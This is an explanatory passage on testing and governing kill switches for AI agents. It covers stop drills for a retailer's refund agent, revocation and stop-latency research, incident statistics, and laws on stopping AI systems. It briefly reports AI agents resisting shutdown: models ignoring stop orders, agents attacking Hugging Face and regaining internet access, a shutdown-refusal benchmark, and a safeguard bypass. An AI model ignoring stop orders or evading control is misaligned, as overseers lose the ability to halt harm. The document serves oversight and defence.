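The testers first write down what will count as a failure, as Khan did for the framework tests, so that nobody can excuse a late refund afterwards. Suppose the retailer allows ten seconds from the order to the last side effect, and also requires that the control panel not show "stopped" before that side effect. The drill then runs like this:

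```
reset the sandbox, load 20 tickets and start the agent
wait until the agent reaches the chosen state
give the stop order through the panel that staff use in production
note when the panel first shows "stopped"
leave everything else running until the watch period ends
read the logs of the payment double, the outbox and the order table
```

An event should trigger the stop order, because a timer will usually fire too early or too late. To stop the agent in the middle of a refund call, the test double for the payment service can signal when it receives the request and hold its reply until the stop order has gone out.

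One recorder should number all the entries, including the stop order, since the clocks of two machines can differ by more than the delay that the testers want to measure. Each double should make its entry at the commit point, which is where Khan placed the log entry in every test tool. An entry made when the call starts would count refunds that never happened. Here is an invented extract:

```
entry   time     recorded by        event
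41      0.0 s    control panel      stop order
42      0.8 s    control panel      shows "stopped"
43      2.1 s    payment double     £40 refund to Ben
44      6.4 s    captured outbox    e-mail to Ben
```

Two side effects occurred after the stop order. The stop latency of 6.4 seconds is within the ten-second limit, but the drill fails because the panel showed "stopped" 5.6 seconds too early.

The watch period has to outlast every delay built into the system. If the payment service sends refunds in batches every 15 minutes, a drill that ends after one minute will miss them. The testers also need a control run with the same tickets and no stop order, like those in Munirathinam's experiment. If the agent normally finishes the tickets in 40 seconds and the stop order comes after 45, an empty log after the order doesn't show that the switch worked.

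### Why a dashboard is not evidence

A dashboard can show "stopped" because the system has saved the stop order, another machine has acknowledged it, or a process has exited. Side effects may continue after any of these events. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured this gap for revoked permissions in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*.

A revocation can be divided into six stages. In the first four, the issuer records the revocation, queues a message about it and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver, which then stores the message. In the fifth, every gateway starts refusing calls and returns a receipt. The sixth requires separate evidence that no side effects occurred during a fixed period.

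In the main experiment, eight gateways held copies of an agent's permission, and two receivers each passed revocations on to four of them. Liu and colleagues blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the revocation looked successful from the issuer's side. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 went to the four disconnected gateways, which allowed them all, and all 112 took effect. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and on a second set of 16 machines. Once the connection was restored, the gateways blocked every call.

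About half the calls got through because of how the experiment was wired, so that share doesn't measure how often such faults occur. The experiment does show that a dashboard relying only on the first four stages cannot detect this fault, because those records are identical whether or not the gateways enforce the kill switch.

Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent running GPT-4.1-mini on ten file and database tasks, twice each. They revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateway, the gateway refused all 31 later calls. When the receiver stored the revocation but did not deliver it, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 side effects.

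Their monitor marks a revocation complete only if every listed gateway has sent a receipt, every expected call has a recorded outcome, the watch period has ended and no side effect has occurred. If a side effect occurs, a late receipt can't change the verdict. But the monitor doesn't cover gateways that nobody listed. The retailer's drill has the same limit, because the payment double's log doesn't record refunds sent through other services.

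### Stopping the agent in each state

A switch that works on an idle agent may fail halfway through a refund, so the testers repeat the drill in each of these states:

| State when the order arrives | How the testers create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | They open Dev's ticket after the order | The agent never starts on the ticket |
| Generating | The model service holds a reply that contains a refund call | The reply arrives, but the harness doesn't run the call |
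| Mid-call | The payment double has the request and delays its answer | At most that one refund lands, and the log keeps its result |
| Awaiting approval | A refund waits for the supervisor, who approves it after the stop | No refund |
| Sub-agents running | A sub-agent with its own credential is handling a claim | The sub-agent stops within the limit, and no replacement starts |
| Queued jobs | Three refunds wait in the retailer's own queue | The jobs stay in the queue for inspection |
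| Flag store unreachable | The testers cut the harness's connection to the store, then give the order | The agent stops when its lease runs out |

Most of these drills don't need a language model. A script can replace the model service and return prepared replies, which makes each state easy to reproduce. Joshi used only scripted replies for 24 of the 30 design decisions in the harness catalogue. The retailer should still run some drills with the live model, which may combine calls in ways nobody thought to script.

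Passing one test is not enough. Joshi's own harness passed the test for the central rule, that no new tool or model request starts after a stop. It still failed the catalogue's checklist item on stopping, because an item fails if any tested part fails.

Teams often skip the drill with the unreachable store because they have to break something to run it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends this kind of test, called chaos testing, for agents. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a service that checks an agent's authority before carrying out its changes, and reports 1,000 test cases in which the service lost contact with the source of revocations. In every case, the service refused to act once its stored copy had expired. The retailer should also start an agent while the store is down, to test the harness's fallback value.

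### What the switch must not do

A switch that halted every agent in the company would pass all the drills in the table. The testers therefore run a second agent alongside the first, such as one that answers delivery questions, and check that stopping the first doesn't reduce the number of tickets the second completes. Lee and colleagues included harmless tasks in KillBench for the same reason.

The agent must also stay stopped. After the stop order, the testers restart the machine, wait for the next scheduled task and put a new ticket in the inbox. They look for any new model request or tool call. If the test lasts only as long as the watch period for side effects, it may end before an overnight job restarts the agent.

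Finally, the switch must reject orders from anyone not authorized to give them. The testers can try sending an order in a customer's message, from a staff account without permission, and from the agent's own account, and they can resend a copy of a genuine order from last week. They should test orders to resume in the same way, since a forged one could restart the overpayments.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests how models respond to shutdown requests. It inserts a request at a chosen point in a recorded run, which need not come from the agent being tested. The model knows the trusted operator's key and can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check to verify the sender. The test records the result of the signature check separately from the shutdown decision, so testers can distinguish a model that obeys strangers from one that recognises the operator and refuses anyway. In a kill switch,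 ordinary software should check the signature, but the retailer can still record the signature result and the shutdown decision separately.

### What to measure

The main figures are the median and worst stop latency, the number of late effects per stop, and the number of failed stops. A late effect is a side effect that occurs after the stop order. A stop fails if it breaks any rule the testers wrote down beforehand, including those on other agents, relaunching and unauthorised orders.

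The median can hide serious faults. Suppose that in 28 of 30 drills the last refund goes through within a second, but in the other two a sub-agent issues one after 40 seconds. The median is under a second, but staff who start correcting accounts after ten seconds will sometimes be too early. They need the longest delay recorded to know how long to wait.

Latency is also a poor measure of harm. One agent might send 15 e-mails in the second after a stop order, while another issues one £200 refund nine seconds after it. It helps to record the type and value of each late effect as well as the count.

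If the agent is still acting when the watch period ends, the testers should record the drill's latency as longer than that period (for example, "more than 20 minutes") and include it when they calculate the median and worst latency. Leaving the drill out would make the switch look faster than it is.

### How many drills a claim needs

If each stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which leads to the same approximation as for a small release:

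```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

30 drills without a failure:       p could be as high as about 10%
300 drills without a failure:      p could be as high as about 1%
3,000 drills without a failure:    p could be as high as about 0.1%
```

A single failure in 30 drills raises the limit to about 15%. If engineers then repair the fault, the system has changed and the count starts again. The same calculation applies to latency. If the slowest of 30 stops took six seconds, up to about 10% of stops could take longer.

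Thirty drills in each of the seven states make 210 in total. If none fails, the limit for that mix of states is about 1.4%, but the limit for each state is still about 10%. Most emergency stops will arrive while the agent is busy, so successful stops while it is idle shouldn't be allowed to improve the average. To reach 1% for every state, the retailer needs about 2,100 drills. If the testers shorten the sandbox's built-in delays so that each drill takes two minutes, the drills would take 70 hours on one sandbox, or seven hours on ten copies.

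The drills also have to be independent, and repeats of the same drill are not. Liu and colleagues got identical counts in all 60 rounds of their main experiment and its repeat, and they did not treat the rounds as 60 random samples. Varying the tickets, the machine and the timing of the order makes each drill more informative.

Random timing can still miss a narrow fault. Suppose the refund agent spends ten seconds on a ticket, and a stop fails only if it arrives in the 20 milliseconds between the harness's check and the refund request. A random order hits that gap 0.2% of the time, so the chance that 300 drills hit it at least once is

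```
1 − (1 − 0.002)^300 ≈ 45%
```

Testers who know about the gap can make the harness pause there and give the order during the pause.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare handles web traffic for other companies' sites. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch, and requests began to fail for customers who accounted for about 28% of that traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explained the outage in a report the same day.

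The engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. They were gradually raising a memory limit in the firewall so that it could inspect larger requests for attacks. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers switched it off through a channel that reaches every server within seconds.

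The firewall works through a list of rules, each with an action such as blocking or logging a request. An "execute" action runs a second list of rules, and the testing tool depended on a rule of this type. The kill switch correctly skipped the rule. But the code that later collected the results was written on the assumption that every execute rule would produce results, so it crashed when there were none, and visitors received a server error.

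The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the start.

Staff had followed their written procedure, and the kill switch had worked in several earlier incidents. The faulty code had been there for years, but staff had never used the switch on an execute rule, so the earlier successes were no evidence that it would work on one.

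To find the fault, a test would have had to switch off an execute rule on the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests between visitors and websites. The newer version did not have the error. The test would also have had to use the affected customers' standard set of firewall rules and follow a request to the end, because a test that checked only whether the kill switch had skipped the rule would have passed. Cloudflare's report lists four types of action, which makes eight combinations across the two proxy versions, few enough to test them all.

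The refund agent could have a similar fault. If an operator switches off the tool that starts sub-agents, the harness might skip the tool correctly but then crash while collecting results from a sub-agent that never started. The retailer should therefore test the switch on every tool it can disable, in every version of the harness still in use, and check that the rest of the system keeps working.

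### Rehearsing in production

A staging sandbox may have three machines where production has thousands, and its testers already have the logins they need. Only a test in production can show whether a stop order reaches every machine, whether the person on call has permission to give it, and how long that person takes to do so.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan that followed the December outage and a longer one in November, reports that security controls kept staff from the tools they needed in both incidents. Some internal systems also depended on services that had failed. In November, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. A retailer could lose access to its kill switch in the same way if the control panel sits behind the company's ordinary login.

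Cloudflare later reported that only a handful of people had been able to use its emergency access, and with few tools. It has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. The report gives no times from the drill, so it is unclear how fast staff were.

The retailer can rehearse a shutdown with a harmless agent whose only tool adds a numbered line to a log once a second. A copy runs in production in every region, on the same harness, flag store and gateway as the refund agent and with the same type of identity. Without warning, a manager alerts the person on call that this agent is misbehaving. That person has to find the right control, log in and stop it. The time from the alert to the stop command shows how quickly staff respond. The last line in each region's log shows when the command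 took effect there, to within about a second.

Some rehearsals should take place at night, or with the usual login system switched off for the person on call. The manager should watch the other agents and be ready to reverse the order, since a rehearsal can cause an outage. If the kill switch has automatic triggers, the harmless agent should set them off too, since they can fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026.

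The harmless agent has its own flag and doesn't make payments, so stopping it doesn't show that the refund agent's flag works. To test that flag, the retailer can stop the real refund agent for a minute at a quiet hour, with staff ready to take over its tickets. This delays a few customers, but it is the closest test to a real emergency.

Production rehearsals will always be too few to establish a low failure rate. After twelve monthly rehearsals without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 22%. Rehearsals are useful for finding faults that can't exist in staging, while the automated drills provide the data for estimating the failure rate.

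### What developers publish

Few measurements of stop latency are public, and none seems to cover the full time from the stop order to the last side effect for a commercial agent in production. The most precise figures come from *Sovereign Execution Broker*. Its service checked for revocations every five seconds and began refusing all requests 2.6 seconds after a revocation on average, and 5.2 seconds at most. These figures are close to what a five-second interval would produce, and they don't cover actions already under way.

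According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA claims its hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. The same paper proposes recording the times of the stop order and the agent's actual stop, so that every real stop produces a measurement of the delay. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking authority that agents have passed to one another, estimates how many actions can follow a revocation by multiplying the agent's rate of action by the sum of the permission's lifetime and the delay in delivering the revocation. It leaves measurements of delivery at production scale to later work.

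Developers disclose more about whether a stop exists than about how well it works. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four agents that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. Some business platforms only offer the options of stopping all agents or withdrawing the deployment, so they would fail the drill that checks whether other agents keep working.

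Information about tests is scarcer. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers published no internal safety test results, and for 23 there was no information on outside testing. Nine agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents, had documented sandboxing, but this refers to restrictions on agents doing real work rather than staging copies.

Staufer and colleagues used only public information up to 31 December 2025 and did not try the stop controls themselves. A company may have a well-tested switch that it never describes, and products may have changed since. No later edition of the index seems to have appeared. The index records whether an agent has a stop control but not how quickly it works, so a buyer who wants to know that has to ask the vendor for drill records or run the drills.

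## Who may stop an agent and when it may restart

Even a well-tested kill switch does nothing until a person or an automatic rule activates it. *The Law of Stop*, a study by the legal scholar Oren Perez, describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Anyone was allowed to press it, but none of them treated it as their job. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

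The retailer therefore has to decide before an incident which signals stop the refund agent automatically, which ones alert a person, and who may stop the agent without asking permission.

### Automatic stops and calls to a person

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends monitors that raise an alert or pause an agent when it behaves unusually, and rules that automatically cut its permissions. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person. The guidance sets no thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own.

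Automatic stops work best for signals that software can recognise reliably and that rarely have an innocent explanation. The retailer might start with these rules:

| Signal | First response | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to use a key that belongs to another system | Automatic suspension | Security staff |
| The agent asks to delete a log | The gateway holds the request | A supervisor |
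| One refund is larger than the price of the faulty item | The gateway holds that refund | A supervisor |
| Refunds in one hour exceed a fixed total | Automatic block on the refund tool | A supervisor |
| Several customers report wrong amounts | Alert to the supervisor, who may suspend the agent at once | An engineer |
| The monitor itself goes silent | Automatic suspension | An engineer |

The guidance also recommends holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. It recommends that system designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision can exempt its own actions.

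Any supervisor on duty should be able to suspend the refund agent without permission, since an unnecessary suspension is easy to reverse. Stopping every agent in the company is more disruptive, so the retailer may want a manager to order it. If the manager doesn't answer within, say, five minutes, the supervisor should be able to stop them all without the manager's order.

Staff also need to know what to do when they are unsure whether to stop an agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the agents that later attacked Hugging Face and advised that stopping them was unnecessary. Under a stricter rule, anyone who wanted to continue the run would have had to show that it was safe. The retailer can adopt such a rule by having software suspend the agent if nobody resolves an alert in time. Managers must then accept some needless stops, because a supervisor who gets into trouble for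 one will hesitate the next time.

### The cost of needless stops

Suppose that suspending the refund agent for ten minutes costs the retailer £200 in staff time and customers' patience, and that a real fault does £4,000 of damage in the same ten minutes. Stopping is worthwhile if

```
chance that the alarm is genuine × £4,000 > £200
chance that the alarm is genuine           > 5%
```

The retailer should therefore stop the agent even if nine in ten such alarms are false. The probability of a real problem needed to justify a stop would be much lower in staging, and much higher for an agent that passes emergency calls to ambulance crews.

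Real faults are rare, so for many monitors the chance that an alarm is real falls below even a 5% threshold. If a monitor checks 10,000 tickets a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 300 false alarms a month. If a real fault begins once a month, the chance that a given alarm marks the start of one is roughly 0.3%. Stopping the agent for every alarm would cost about £60,000 a month to prevent £4,000 of damage.

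The retailer could instead require three alarms within ten minutes. A real fault soon produces several, while false alarms are usually spread through the day. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random events, gives:

```
average false alarms in ten minutes:           10 / 144 ≈ 0.07
chance of three or more in ten minutes:        ≈ 0.000053
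needless stops in a month (4,320 periods):     ≈ 0.23
```

That is about one needless stop every four months, and roughly four in five stops would be genuine. But a real fault runs until the third alarm. False alarms may also cluster, for instance on the first day of a sale, when many orders look unusual.

An attacker who learns the rule could shut down refunds by sending three strange claims from three accounts. Repeated false alarms might also lead staff to raise the threshold or ignore the monitor, which would help someone exploit the agent later. The retailer could count only alarms about customers with earlier orders, which makes the attack more expensive but misses faults that affect new customers. It could also pause refunds to the flagged accounts first and suspend the whole agent only if the alarms spread.

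Some stops are right even when an attacker causes them. If a hostile message leads the agent to try another system's key, the agent is no longer safe to run, whatever the attacker wanted.

### Narrowing the agent instead of stopping it

A complete stop is often more than the fault requires. The Australian guidance recommends graceful degradation, which means that an agent keeps partly working when some of its functions fail. It also recommends reducing an agent's autonomy after failures. The retailer might let the agent pay refunds up to £50 and have it send larger ones to staff. Anna would get her £40 immediately, and Ben's £200 would wait for a supervisor, who would probably notice the mistake. Customers would keep most of the service, and supervisors would hesitate less to limit the agent than to stop it completely.

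An operator can also steer a running agent by giving it a new instruction. This takes seconds and keeps the agent's work. But most models in Munirathinam's experiments ignored even a plain order to stop, so steering is better suited to faults such as an unfriendly tone than to faults that move money.

The main objection to narrowing is that operators seldom know the full extent of a fault when they have to act. The faulty instructions made the agent refund whole orders, including small ones. If a customer has bought two £20 mugs and one is broken, the agent pays £40 instead of £20, and a £50 limit would not stop it. Choosing the right restriction also takes time, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

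Refunds can wait a few minutes, so suspending the refund agent first is usually better. Restricting an agent first makes more sense when stopping it completely would be dangerous, or when the fault clearly lies in one tool.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Removing 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part left 1,213.

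In 972 of these (80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as one with no stop.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies or other private bodies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is a kill switch in the narrow sense, was the least common method, with 32 cases. Such cut-offs may be undercounted, because one that works early may prevent the harm that would have led to a report.

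Perez also asked what could have stopped each system. The percentages and counts in *The Law of Stop* give this breakdown by how independently the system acted:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 |

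In 506 of the 632 cases across all systems where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was legal, meaning that the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use. For agentic systems, however, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, too few to say much about whether an agent that issues refunds needs a better switch.

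The table also shows that people left an available stop unused in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents where the system was not stopped (57%), compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. If the coding is right, failure to use an existing stop was a more common problem for agentic systems than the lack of one, so installing a switch without deciding who will press it solves less than half of the problem.

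The coding is uncertain, however. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, that 60% gives an agreement score of 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements by rules written beforehand and decided the agentic and physical cases personally. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five. The classification of autonomy is among the least reliable, and the comparison of technical and legal gaps by type of system was not part of the original plan.

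The database collects reported harms and near misses, so a stop that prevents an accident may never appear in it. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that kill switches fail four times in five. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved resistance to being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and operators' first attempts to correct xAI's Grok chatbot failed in 2025. The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

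### When a government orders the stop

In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The case shows what can happen when an authority acts without a procedure made for the purpose. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

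The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be "grounded in technical facts". The stop also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to defend computer systems, so it is unclear whether the stop reduced risk overall.

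The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a model that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method. The order had no published standard for lifting it, so customers couldn't tell what evidence would be enough or when to expect the models back.

In a related dispute, according to *The Law of Stop*, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the government's influence rested on voluntary agreements. The delay did not interrupt customers' work, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 did. A retailer that relies on an outside model should have people or a tested backup ready to take over, because neither the provider nor the government needs the retailer's permission to stop the model.

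### What the rules require

Few rules deal with stopping AI systems. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop, and three apply to a system in operation. These are the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer bring them to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider has to build in this ability. The organisation using the system assigns the overseers and, under Article 26(5), has to suspend use in some circumstances. No public authority can operate the stop button. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk under the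 Act, but an ordinary refund agent probably would not.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind most agents. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order would affect the retailer in the same way as the withdrawal of Fable 5.

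South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution is set up to use it. Vietnam's law is more specific. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, which can also order a suspension.

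Financial regulators already require kill switches for algorithmic trading. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Compliance staff must have either access to this "kill functionality" or direct contact at all times with someone who does. Knight Capital had no procedure for such a stop in 2012.

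The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is advisory but applies to agents of all sizes. It recommends that people be able to monitor and interrupt an agent during a task, and that organisations assign responsibility for errors and harmful outcomes. An organisation that follows it still has to decide how quickly a stop must take effect, what each stop covers and under what conditions the agent may restart.

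### Bills in the United States

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to restrict users, disable individual capabilities and shut a model down completely. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

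The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require the company to disable one capability. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that the measures were in place. Officials could then inspect the results rather than rely on that confirmation.

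Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) argues against the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, considers it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety. The June directive took effect within days of a release, which weakens his first objection, but its breadth supports his worry about misuse. A legal minimum would still help at any company without a working switch, provided that inspectors tested the switch instead of reading a description of it.

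TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that shutdown orders would also disrupt businesses the bill doesn't cover. The retailer is far too small to be a covered developer, but an order against its model provider could stop its refund agent.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, is closer to the retailer's situation. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that it seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* describes a much stricter bill from the same time that would prohibit AI programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

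Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an independent evaluator would have up to 72 hours to report a severe risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model's release. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from an unexplained order like the one in June. But this procedure is too slow to stop a running agent, which could make more than 500,000 writes in 72 hours at two a second. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, also aims for testing before release.

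| Measure | Whom it addresses | Does it cover the retailer's own agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Only for high-risk uses | Law; duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models | No, but it can remove the model they use | Law |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Investment firms | No, unless the company trades as one | Law |
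| Guidance from six cyber agencies | Organisations that build or use agents | Yes | Advice |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI developers | No, but it can stop the model they use | Bill, referred to a House subcommittee by early October 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Government and corporate networks | Probably | Bill, introduced September 2026 |
| Anthropic's proposed bill | AI laboratories | No | Proposal |

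### Before the agent restarts

Many people should be able to stop an agent but few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken stop leaves customers waiting, while a mistaken restart repeats the damage. For example, California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, and to resume only after a human moderator had reviewed the case.

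The retailer has to know what caused Ben's overpayment before it restarts the refund agent. Repairing the faults already found may not be enough, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when agents got back onto the internet about a day after its cyber tests resumed. Engineers should be able to reproduce the overpayment in staging with the faulty instructions and make it disappear by changing only those instructions. If it also occurs with the old instructions, they have found the wrong cause.

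Staff then reconcile the agent's effects by comparing its log with the payment provider's records and deciding what to do about each difference. The order record must show that staff are recovering Ben's £160, even if the money isn't back in the retailer's account yet. Carla's payment also needs a final status. The retailer can restart the agent for new tickets before all the old cases are settled, as long as the agent can't act on the old ones.

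The agent also needs new credentials if an intruder may have copied the old ones or the agent used them outside its task. Staff should revoke the old keys everywhere, including those held by sub-agents, but leave the new ones inactive until someone approves the restart. Otherwise, replacing a key could restart the agent by accident. Even if the agent was stopped because of an ordinary fault in the instructions, a new key makes it easy to tell calls made after the restart from earlier calls that arrive late.

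Engineers test the fix on the tickets the agent mishandled and on similar ones it handled correctly, since new instructions could make it underpay customers. They also repeat the stop drills. The staff who answer the monitor's alerts should know what the fault looked like so they can recognise it if it returns.

Finally, one named person approves the restart. This should be someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix, with enough authority to keep the agent off even when managers are pressing to clear the backlog. The approver should specify the exact version of the model, instructions and tools, so that changing any of them requires a new approval. They should also specify how much traffic the agent gets at first and what result would make the supervisor suspend it again.

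Sometimes nobody finds the cause. A model may have made a rare mistake that engineers can't reproduce, or the log may lack the message that led to it. The named person can then restart the agent with permission only to look up orders and draft replies, while staff handle payments.
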